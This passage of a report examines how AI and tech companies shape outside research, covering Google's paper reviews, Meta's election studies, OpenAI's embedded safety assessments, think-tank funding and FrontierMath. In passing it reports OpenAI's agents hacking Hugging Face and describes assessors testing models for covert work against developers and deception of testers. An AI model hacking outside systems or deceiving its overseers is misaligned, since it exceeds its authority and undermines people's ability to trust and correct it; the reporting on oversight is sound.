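- **Memorised text.** A study showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted passages from their training material. The authors removed a discussion of the legal risks, and Google then published the technical finding.

The recommendation paper is the most serious of the three cases, because its readers got a more favourable account of the technology than the first draft gave. In the study of memorised text, readers still got the main result and could work out some of the legal problems themselves.

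Google had produced more than 1,000 research projects in the previous year, according to Dean, so three papers can show that its reviewers sometimes changed the tone of research, but not how often. Reuters learned of these changes from people who described or shared internal drafts and messages. Gebru's dismissal made news around the world, but someone who read only the published papers would have had no reason to suspect that they had been changed.

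### Where the pressure entered

The six questions about independence give different answers for the think tank and for the company:

| Question | Open Markets, 2017 | Google's researchers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topic? | Lynn's group | The researchers, after consulting lawyers and public relations staff on sensitive subjects |
| Who held the data? | Mostly public sources | Google, for studies of its own products; "Stochastic Parrots" drew mainly on published research |
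| Who did the analysis? | Lynn's group | Google staff, some with outside co-authors |
| Who approved publication? | Slaughter expected to see the statement first | Google's managers |
| Who worded the public version? | Lynn's group | The authors, sometimes at reviewers' request |
| Who paid? | Google and the Schmidts, among many donors | Google |

Nobody accused Google of falsifying data in either case. At New America, the pressure came from the need to keep donors happy, which led Slaughter to claim a say over publication that Lynn thought she did not have. Google had more direct control over its own researchers because it employed them and its managers could refuse to release their papers.

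Lynn could take most of what he needed with him when he left, including his staff and contacts, and he could study his subject from court rulings and public records. Gebru lost her job, her team and any access to Google's systems. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations, including MacArthur and Ford. The money was a good start for a small institute but far too little to build models like the ones she had criticised.

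"Stochastic Parrots" was published partly because Bender did not work for Google and could publish it whatever Google decided. If every author had been a Google employee, the company could probably have stopped it. An outside co-author is therefore a useful safeguard for a paper, but does not protect the careers of the employees who worked on it.

### What has changed at Google since

In February 2021 Google's research managers promised staff they would change the review procedure by the middle of the year. It is unclear how much of the 2020 process survives. The best-known later change came in 2025 at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and was mostly about competition.

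The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

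A six-month delay is a fairly mild way to protect a commercial secret because it has an end date, unlike OpenAI's reported rule of keeping a problem private until the company has a solution. The more worrying allegation, reported in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, is that DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, which would be a clear case of selective publication.

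But the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, even though publishing it would have helped Google. The Financial Times attributed one such decision to a fear of seeming to start a feud, but a person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the laboratory did not block papers about security flaws. DeepMind's managers may therefore have been avoiding controversy as well as protecting their own products. Either way, outsiders would be misled, because they would see fewer comparisons in which any leading model did badly.

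DeepMind does not appear to have relaxed the rules since. In August, Fortune (2026) linked the rules to figures from Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI researchers. DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, and a quarter of those who left in the past year had gone to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suspect that the tighter rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but rivals were also offering a lot of money, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed. It is also unclear how Google applies its rules to economics, which matters more now that it publishes on AI and work, as it did in July 2026, and has hired the economist Alexander Imas.

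Google has also changed who oversees its research on harm. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind, closer to the people building the models. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, Google announced in August 2026 that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility at DeepMind would move away from the model builders to join global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

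Staff objected that they would lose independence and know less about what the model builders were doing. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a further concern that the team would be worse at spotting dangers in new models. The new reporting line resembles the one critics disliked at OpenAI. The change probably matters most for the psychological research, because a lobbyist can more easily dispute whether a chatbot harms lonely people than whether it gave correct instructions for a weapon.

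Dean is leaving to start a company in which Google will invest, and Demis Hassabis is moving from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). These changes in leadership also make it harder to use Google's actions in 2020 to predict how it will treat awkward research.

In November 2026 The Washington Post reported a dispute about what DeepMind's staff may say in public. Most of the London employees had signed contracts that forbid them to disparage the company, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), and dozens had discussed the clause in an internal group. One employee said the public had a right to know about possible harm and often learned of it only from insiders. Lawyers may doubt that Google could enforce such a clause, but it can frighten people even if it never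 reaches a court. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration in the London office.

Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it for new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remain in dispute, and their wording bans criticism for life. Think tanks can impose similar terms. Washingtonian found that New America's severance packages included non-disparagement agreements, which few departing staff could afford to refuse. Lynn criticised New America publicly after rejecting Slaughter's proposed truce, but a DeepMind researcher on an old contract who did the same would have to trust Google not to enforce the clause.

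## Outside academics working with company data

OpenAI holds the records of how people use ChatGPT at work, so an outside economist who wants to study them usually does so jointly with the company. Outsiders help choose the questions, design the study and write the paper, while the company decides which data they can see and in what form. In the strictest version, outsiders specify an analysis, the company's staff run it, and the outsiders see only tables of results.

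Respected outside academics give the company credibility, so they have some bargaining power before they sign. They have much less after three years of work, when leaving would mean losing the papers.

### The 2020 election study

The most ambitious joint study so far was about social media. Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let academics examine how Facebook and Instagram affected voters in the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and picked its other 15 members, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The main terms were:

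- Meta did not pay the academics, though it covered the costs of the research.
- The team pre-registered its studies.
- Meta said that neither the company nor its researchers could restrict or tamper with findings, whether or not they were favourable.
- Meta's employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains.
- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched the whole process and was free to comment on it publicly.

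These terms are better than those of any in-house team discussed so far. The second and third work well together, because outsiders can check Meta's promise against the list of registered studies. The fourth is the weak point, because the academics had to trust Meta's employees to extract the right records and could hardly ask for data they didn't know Meta had.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the experiments. The researchers studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, they removed political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group, while the rest saw ads as usual. Because the choice was random, any difference between users with and without political ads that was larger than random variation would have to come from the ads.

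They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, campaign donations, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. This was true of Democrats and Republicans separately. The study was large enough to detect very small effects. If half of the Facebook users had their ads removed, it would usually have detected an average change of about 0.03 standard deviations. An uneven split or missing survey answers would raise that figure somewhat.

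The result doesn't show that political ads are ineffective in general, because most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, who had little reason to change their minds, and the most common ads asked for money. The experiment also can't show what would happen if nobody saw political ads, because campaigns would spend their money elsewhere. Still, only Meta could have removed ads from so many feeds, so outsiders could not have learned this much alone. The paper came out in March 2026, more than five years after the election.

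### Wagner's verdict

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* as "Independence by Permission". He judged the studies rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy, but argued that future collaborations between companies and universities should not copy the project. In his view, the academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. People who cite Wagner often mention only his praise or only his criticism, but Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes both.

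*How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports that Wagner found Meta had mostly kept its promises. He objected to its influence over the agenda, since the company was closely involved in the research questions, the methods and the order of work. In *Does social media polarize voters?*, he gave the example of Meta's researchers, who expected the experiments that changed people's feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner said one could read this as an attempt to make the first big headlines say that Facebook did little harm to democracy and needed few new rules.

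That reading may be unfair to Meta, because a team can finish one paper before another for ordinary reasons. But if it is right, Meta influenced the public debate without changing any numbers. In July 2023, journalists covered the first four papers as the project's results, although the team had planned 16. Pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because a registry shows which studies exist but doesn't control which come out first.

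Meta's own public summary, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), quotes Wagner's statement that the changes to people's feeds had not reduced polarisation, and credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence". Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* accuses the company of attacking a straw man, because Meta presented the findings as a reply to people who call it a primary source of political conflict, though its serious critics do not. A contract could have prevented some of this by requiring Meta to get the lead academics' approval for any press release about their findings.

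Times Higher Education reported that some of the academics involved thought the project had shown the great value of access to such data but, like Wagner, warned against repeating the model.

### The emergency changes to the feed

A later dispute exposed a problem the contract did not cover. In one of the first four papers, Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues tested whether the algorithm that ranks posts affects people's politics. They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and showed a randomly chosen part of each group the newest posts first. After three months, those users had spent less time on the platforms and seen more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed.

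In a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues argued that the comparison was misleading. Around the election, Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its news feed, some of them meant to reduce misinformation. Bagchi's team found that the share of untrustworthy news in what users viewed fell by at least 24 percent. So for much of the experiment, the people who were supposed to have the ordinary feed had a temporary version with less untrustworthy news.

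If the two feeds normally contained equal amounts of misinformation, and the emergency changes cut the amount in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent without affecting the other, the experiment would find about 32 percent more misinformation in the newest-first feed (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32). Readers would then wrongly credit Meta's usual algorithm with reducing misinformation. The real distortion was probably smaller, because the experiment began in September and the main changes came in November.

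Guess and colleagues replied that they had already warned in their paper that the results could have been different under other algorithms or policies. This is a fair defence. The random comparison is valid for the period it covered, and Bagchi's letter does not show that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's politics. But the letter is right that the experiment couldn't establish the broader conclusion many readers drew, that Facebook's normal algorithm reduces misinformation.

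Meta had good reasons to make the changes during a tense election, and there is no sign that it made them to influence the study. But the dispute shows that a company in a joint study controls the product as well as the data. AI developers replace their models far more often than Meta rebuilds its feed, so an economist who compares ChatGPT users with non-users over a year would need a dated list of every change to the model, its price and its usage limits. The contract should require the company to provide that list.

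### Joint studies with AI companies

The best-known joint paper from an AI developer is "How People Use ChatGPT", which Tom Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig helped write before they left OpenAI. David Deming, a Harvard economist, was the only one of its seven authors without a post at OpenAI. Nobody on the team read users' messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories. To study occupations, the team matched a sample of users to employment records inside a secure system that released figures only for groups of at least 100 people.

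These rules protect users well. The paper is much less informative about who could have stopped its release. OpenAI employed most of the authors and owned the figures, so Deming could not have published the study alone. He had some influence because he could have embarrassed OpenAI by taking his name off the study, but the public would then have lost the findings.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR had clearer terms on release, because it limited in writing what the company could object to. It was closer to the Meta model, except that each outside group designed its own study.

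OpenAI has also started work with academics on education. Its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes tools for following students over long periods, and quotes Susanna Loeb, a Stanford professor who wants to know how AI can support learning and students' confidence. Long studies depend on the company's goodwill for longer than short ones do, but they are badly needed because a student who gets better marks with ChatGPT this term may have learned less by next year.

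Access to company data will probably matter more in future. At OpenAI's event *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (April 2026), the company's economists discussed AI and work with Daniel Rock of Wharton and Gregor Schubert of UCLA. Alex Martin Richmond, an OpenAI labour economist, said it was hard to tell whether AI had automated a task or only helped with it, partly because people have to check what the AI did. But as workers hand more to AI agents, Richmond added, OpenAI can observe how they deal with code, documents, slides and emails, which gives it a clearer picture of how work is changing. If so, economists may be able to use this data to answer some of the questions that Pamela Mishkin thought it could not answer. Economists without access would fall further behind, and the people in the data would need stronger privacy protection.

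### OpenAI's rules for outside assessors

AI companies have recently gone further with safety research and let outsiders work on their premises. On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot:

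- Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers
- METR, which is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its type
- Transluce, a nonprofit that is to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models

The assignments are narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to work with a handful of models, selected tests, and many records of earlier training and test runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*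 (2026) describes a larger project involving six people over four months.

**Disputes.** Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, though the published terms don't guarantee that the committee will overrule anyone. This gives Transluce an advantage over OpenAI's economists, who have no publicly known route of appeal if a manager shelves their work.

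**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for conflicts and security. Its protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These matter because the existing standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, has large gaps. It covers whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses job offers and recent jobs, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and "No" was still the correct entry on the form.

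Bak-Coleman also mentions Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his former job. He left unhappy with OpenAI, so any bias could just as easily be against the company, but readers should know about his former job either way. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

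Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee gets the full version. Apollo's terms add that OpenAI may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

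Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

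Before the pilot, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilot was a six-week visit, which is far less than the paper recommended.

Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The dispute is too recent to judge, but it shows why the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo had insisted on, was valuable. Without that right, readers of the final report might have assumed that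 Apollo had examined everything it wanted to.

### Which rules would suit economic research

The right to describe refusals would apply to economics almost unchanged, and may be the most useful of the rules. If an outside economist asked OpenAI for figures on business customers and the company declined, the economist could report the refusal so that readers knew where evidence was missing. The appeal route would also apply, though a committee on safety and security is poorly suited to judging a dispute about wages. Economists would need to send the full report to someone else, perhaps a board member with that responsibility or a government statistical agency.

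Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods are at least as necessary in economics, now that AI developers hire professors who are on leave from their universities. They should cover job talks, consulting and company shares over several years. The company's right to approve staff makes sense for security but is riskier, because a company could use it to keep out an economist who had criticised the company. Companies should therefore have to give written reasons for a rejection.

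Delaying publication so that a company can fix the problem makes sense for safety flaws. For findings about jobs, such a delay would have much the same faults as OpenAI's reported rule of waiting for a solution before publishing. A few weeks to check those findings for factual errors and breaches of privacy would be enough.

Redaction also causes more trouble in economics. An assessor can usually say that a model deceived its testers and leave out the technical details. In economics the confidential detail is often the finding itself, such as how many customers cut their staff after buying an AI agent, or how much revenue the company expects from replacing call centres. If the company can remove any non-public information, it could remove the result. Before the research starts, the contract would have to list what counts as confidential. For the same reason, the ban on publishing about internal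 models would rule out much of the forecasting for which outsiders most need company access.

The timetable would also need to be longer. Six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests, but employers take years to reorganise work around a new technology. Economists would need the same data, defined in the same way, at regular intervals, and a promise that the company will not stop supplying it after a bad result.

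The hardest difference to deal with is that economists need records of what real workers and businesses do, while much of a safety assessor's evidence comes from tests and training runs. Meta had its own staff handle the raw data, which protects privacy but requires outsiders to place a lot of trust in the company. A company could reduce the need for that trust by letting one or two outsiders work on site and repeat a random selection of the analyses from the original records, under confidentiality rules like those Transluce accepted.

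## Think tanks that depend on AI companies for money, data or jobs

Brookings, RAND and METR all have ties to the AI industry they write about, although no AI developer owns them. Brookings takes donations from Amazon and Google. RAND has taken millions from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. METR refuses money from AI companies but tests models that they let it use for free. Staff at all three could also leave to work for AI developers, which pay salaries that no think tank can match.

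### Who funds them, and under what rules

The Brookings Institution, a large general think tank in Washington, takes money directly from AI developers. In the year to June 2025, Amazon gave it $500,000 to $999,999, Meta $250,000 to $499,999, and Microsoft $100,000 to $249,999, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026). Google was not on that list, but Brookings (2026) reported in its next update that Google's charitable arm and Amazon each gave $500,000 to $999,999 in the second half of 2025. Brookings' biggest donors are foundations and rich individuals who give at least $2 million each, so it could probably survive losing any one technology company.

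Brookings relies mostly on disclosure and on its scholars' control over their own work. Its *Donor guidelines* bar companies from giving anonymously, and Brookings names any funder that paid specifically for a report or event in that report or at that event. Scholars have the final word on their research, and Brookings turns away donors who seek to compromise it. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires staff to get written approval to hold a material interest in an organisation that directly funds their work.

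These rules should help a scholar resist a donor who demands changes to a paper. They would help less in a case like New America's, where the chief executive worried about a donor's reaction, though nobody has shown that the donor asked for anything. Gifts for general support are also harder for readers to notice than gifts for a particular study. Someone reading a Brookings paper on AI and jobs might have to look up the donor list to learn that Amazon supports Brookings.

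Brookings still discloses more than some of its peers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft in *Our Supporters* among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past year. The list doesn't show whether Anthropic gave $11,000 or $1 million, and it includes an anonymous donor.

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and is now far larger than most think tanks, with revenue of $467 million in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*. RAND's account of its funding lists US government agencies, allied governments, foundations and the private sector among its sponsors. RAND acknowledges that clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. However, it says its Center on AI, Security, and Technology independently initiates much of its research,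 which donors pay for. The centre therefore depends less on government clients and more on donors than the rest of RAND does.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a stricter policy when it published *Conflict of interest*, while another charity still sponsored it. It said it did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, which left it free to accept them later. Most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.8 million in June 2025.

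GovAI's closest link to a developer was its founder, Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board while he was head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI asked anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the relevant decision, and anyone with a strong conflict not to share their opinion of it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a founder, whose colleagues probably know what he thinks.

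METR, which studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, has the strictest rule of the four. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The rule also allows donations from people who made their fortunes at a developer and then left. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Wendy Schmidt and her husband, Eric, the former Google chairman at the centre of the New America dispute.

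| Organisation | Main sources of money | Money from AI developers | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Foundations, individuals, companies | Accepts it and publishes names and ranges | Staff may leave for jobs there |
| RAND | Governments, foundations, private sector | Accepts private-sector sponsors | Its president became a trustee of Anthropic in 2023 |
| GovAI | Mostly Open Philanthropy | Did not "currently" accept it | Its founder worked at DeepMind |
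| METR | Foundations and individuals | Refuses it, and refuses donations from frontier companies' staff | Free use of models |

A ban on company money doesn't guarantee a wide range of donors. GovAI had one dominant funder, a foundation that has also given heavily to RAND's work on AI. Brookings, which takes money from AI companies, has hundreds of donors.

### The 2023 dispute over Open Philanthropy

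Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wants governments to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, Politico, October 2023) described how Open Philanthropy's money had spread through the institutions that advise Congress on AI.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. RAND and Brookings have both hosted its fellows, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. US law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries while they work for the government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. By late 2023, Horizon fellows worked for three senators leading the Senate's efforts on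 AI legislation. A fellow in the office of a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had come straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) since 2019, and supplied almost all of its funding. It also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity the next month, both to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He used the $5.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

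The two gifts came to 3.3 percent of RAND's revenue that year, about the same share that Google and the Schmidts had provided at New America. RAND as a whole therefore looks fairly safe from pressure, but a few million dollars matters a great deal to its AI researchers, so they may be more exposed than the percentage suggests.

Bordelon also reported links between Open Philanthropy and AI developers. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just become one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

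Critics concluded that the money served the companies. Several experts in the network wanted the government to license advanced AI, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that this would entrench the few firms that could cope with licensing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows had a conflict of interest when they helped write laws on subjects in which their backers had a stake. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also feared that the money would lead Congress to spend its limited attention on hypothetical disasters and neglect bias, privacy and misinformation.

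The people and organisations involved replied:

- Mike Levine, for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided and argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the biggest companies most.
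- Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, or send fellows to particular offices.
- Jeffrey Hiday, for RAND, said strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its findings. RAND had reviewed Matheny's role at Anthropic, he said, and Matheny had no financial interest in the company.
- Moskovitz promised that any profit from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy.

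The claim of a financial motive is weak. Open Philanthropy's network was promoting licensing, but Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Sam Altman of OpenAI did favour licensing, but Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares.

There is better evidence that the foundation shaped the agenda. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of another policy network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the plan wasn't final. That may be true, but voters and rival experts had no chance to criticise a proposal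 that congressional staff had already seen.

Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which also qualifies Horizon's denial of screening. In the same document, it promised to value ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some fellows.

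A foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe will naturally look for researchers who believe the same, and its money lets them do more work and hire more people. Congress then hears more from them than it would if another billionaire had been equally keen on privacy. This can happen without anyone being bribed or told what to write, and the researchers' papers may be entirely honest. Zwetsloot himself attributed the programme's success to Congress having too few technical experts of its own to stand up to corporate lobbyists, and fellowships would matter much less if it hired more.

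### RAND and the Biden executive order

The dispute grew in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised the report and quoted Hiday's reply that RAND exists to research important subjects and share that research.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 to demand details. Cruz pointed out that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks before Biden signed it. Politico had reported that RAND staff wrote substantial drafts, especially for the section that required developers to report their training and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations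 for some provisions.

The overlap suggests that RAND had influence, but it doesn't show that the influence was improper, since the official had made the same recommendations in public testimony. Cruz's letter is also unreliable on RAND's finances. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he cited a year-old announcement as proof that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic. Much of the letter accuses the Biden administration of wanting to censor conservatives, which has little to do with who pays for RAND's research.

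Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND after this attention, giving it another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a separate gift of $6 million to the technology and security centre that later became part of RAND's AI centre. Matheny had discretion over both gifts, which gives RAND more freedom than a grant for a named study would. It also means that the foundation gave much of the money because it trusted him.

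### Anthropic's wealth and the groups that judge Anthropic

In 2023, critics worried about one early investor in Anthropic. The company has since become so valuable that its staff could be among the largest donors to AI safety research. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The Washington Post's *AI's economic reckoning* reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic who will soon be worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars are exploring philanthropy as both companies prepare to go public. An employee with $100 million would have more than four times the largest grant ever listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI.

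Many of these people care about AI safety and know people who work on it, so some of the money will probably go to groups that assess Anthropic. This could skew the field even if no donor complained about a report. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe that it is better for a careful company to build powerful AI than to leave it to others. They would probably see more value in a group that tests Claude and suggests improvements than in one that wants Anthropic to stop. If they gave to the work they admired, the first group would grow faster. An evaluator that got half its budget from people with their savings in Anthropic shares might also hesitate to publish something that could hurt the share price.

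This concern can be overstated. Anthropic's employees disagree with each other and with the company, and some may deliberately fund its critics. Governments and older foundations also pay for AI safety research. There is no public case of an evaluator softening a finding to please donors who work at Anthropic, and no reliable total of how much those donors give. The concern is mostly about what could happen after the share sales.

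METR can't accept donations from employees of AI developers, according to its *Why donate?*. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, used to describe a looser policy, under which METR was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter policy costs METR money from people who might have been its most generous supporters. METR also competes with their employers for staff, and Barnes named rising pay at those companies as a constraint on hiring. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, still accepts gifts from AI company employees who are not executives.

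Even METR's rule has gaps, because money can reach METR indirectly. METR accepts grants from pooled funds, in which professional managers decide how to spend many people's donations. An Anthropic employee's donation to such a fund could therefore reach METR without the employee directing it there. Moskovitz's promise to give away his profits removes his personal gain, but a rise in Anthropic's value still leaves his foundation more money to grant, including to groups that study Anthropic.

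### How OpenAI came to own an independent benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models, and people trust one more if no developer controls it. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Many of the problems would take a human specialist hours or days, and a model gets a point only for a correct final answer (Our World in Data, 2026). Epoch AI had the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed sign secrecy agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, so that no developer could train a model on the answers.

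On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the previous best model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who worked on the benchmark had not known that OpenAI was involved.

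A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then forced the details out. In reply to it, and later in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI's staff acknowledged four things that they had not made public:

- OpenAI had commissioned the 300 main problems and owned them.
- It had both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would keep.
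- Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, and got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.
- OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He blamed the contract for the secrecy, but it explains only part of it, because it barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Staff told some of the mathematicians about the company money and not others, so Epoch AI was itself responsible for much of the failure.

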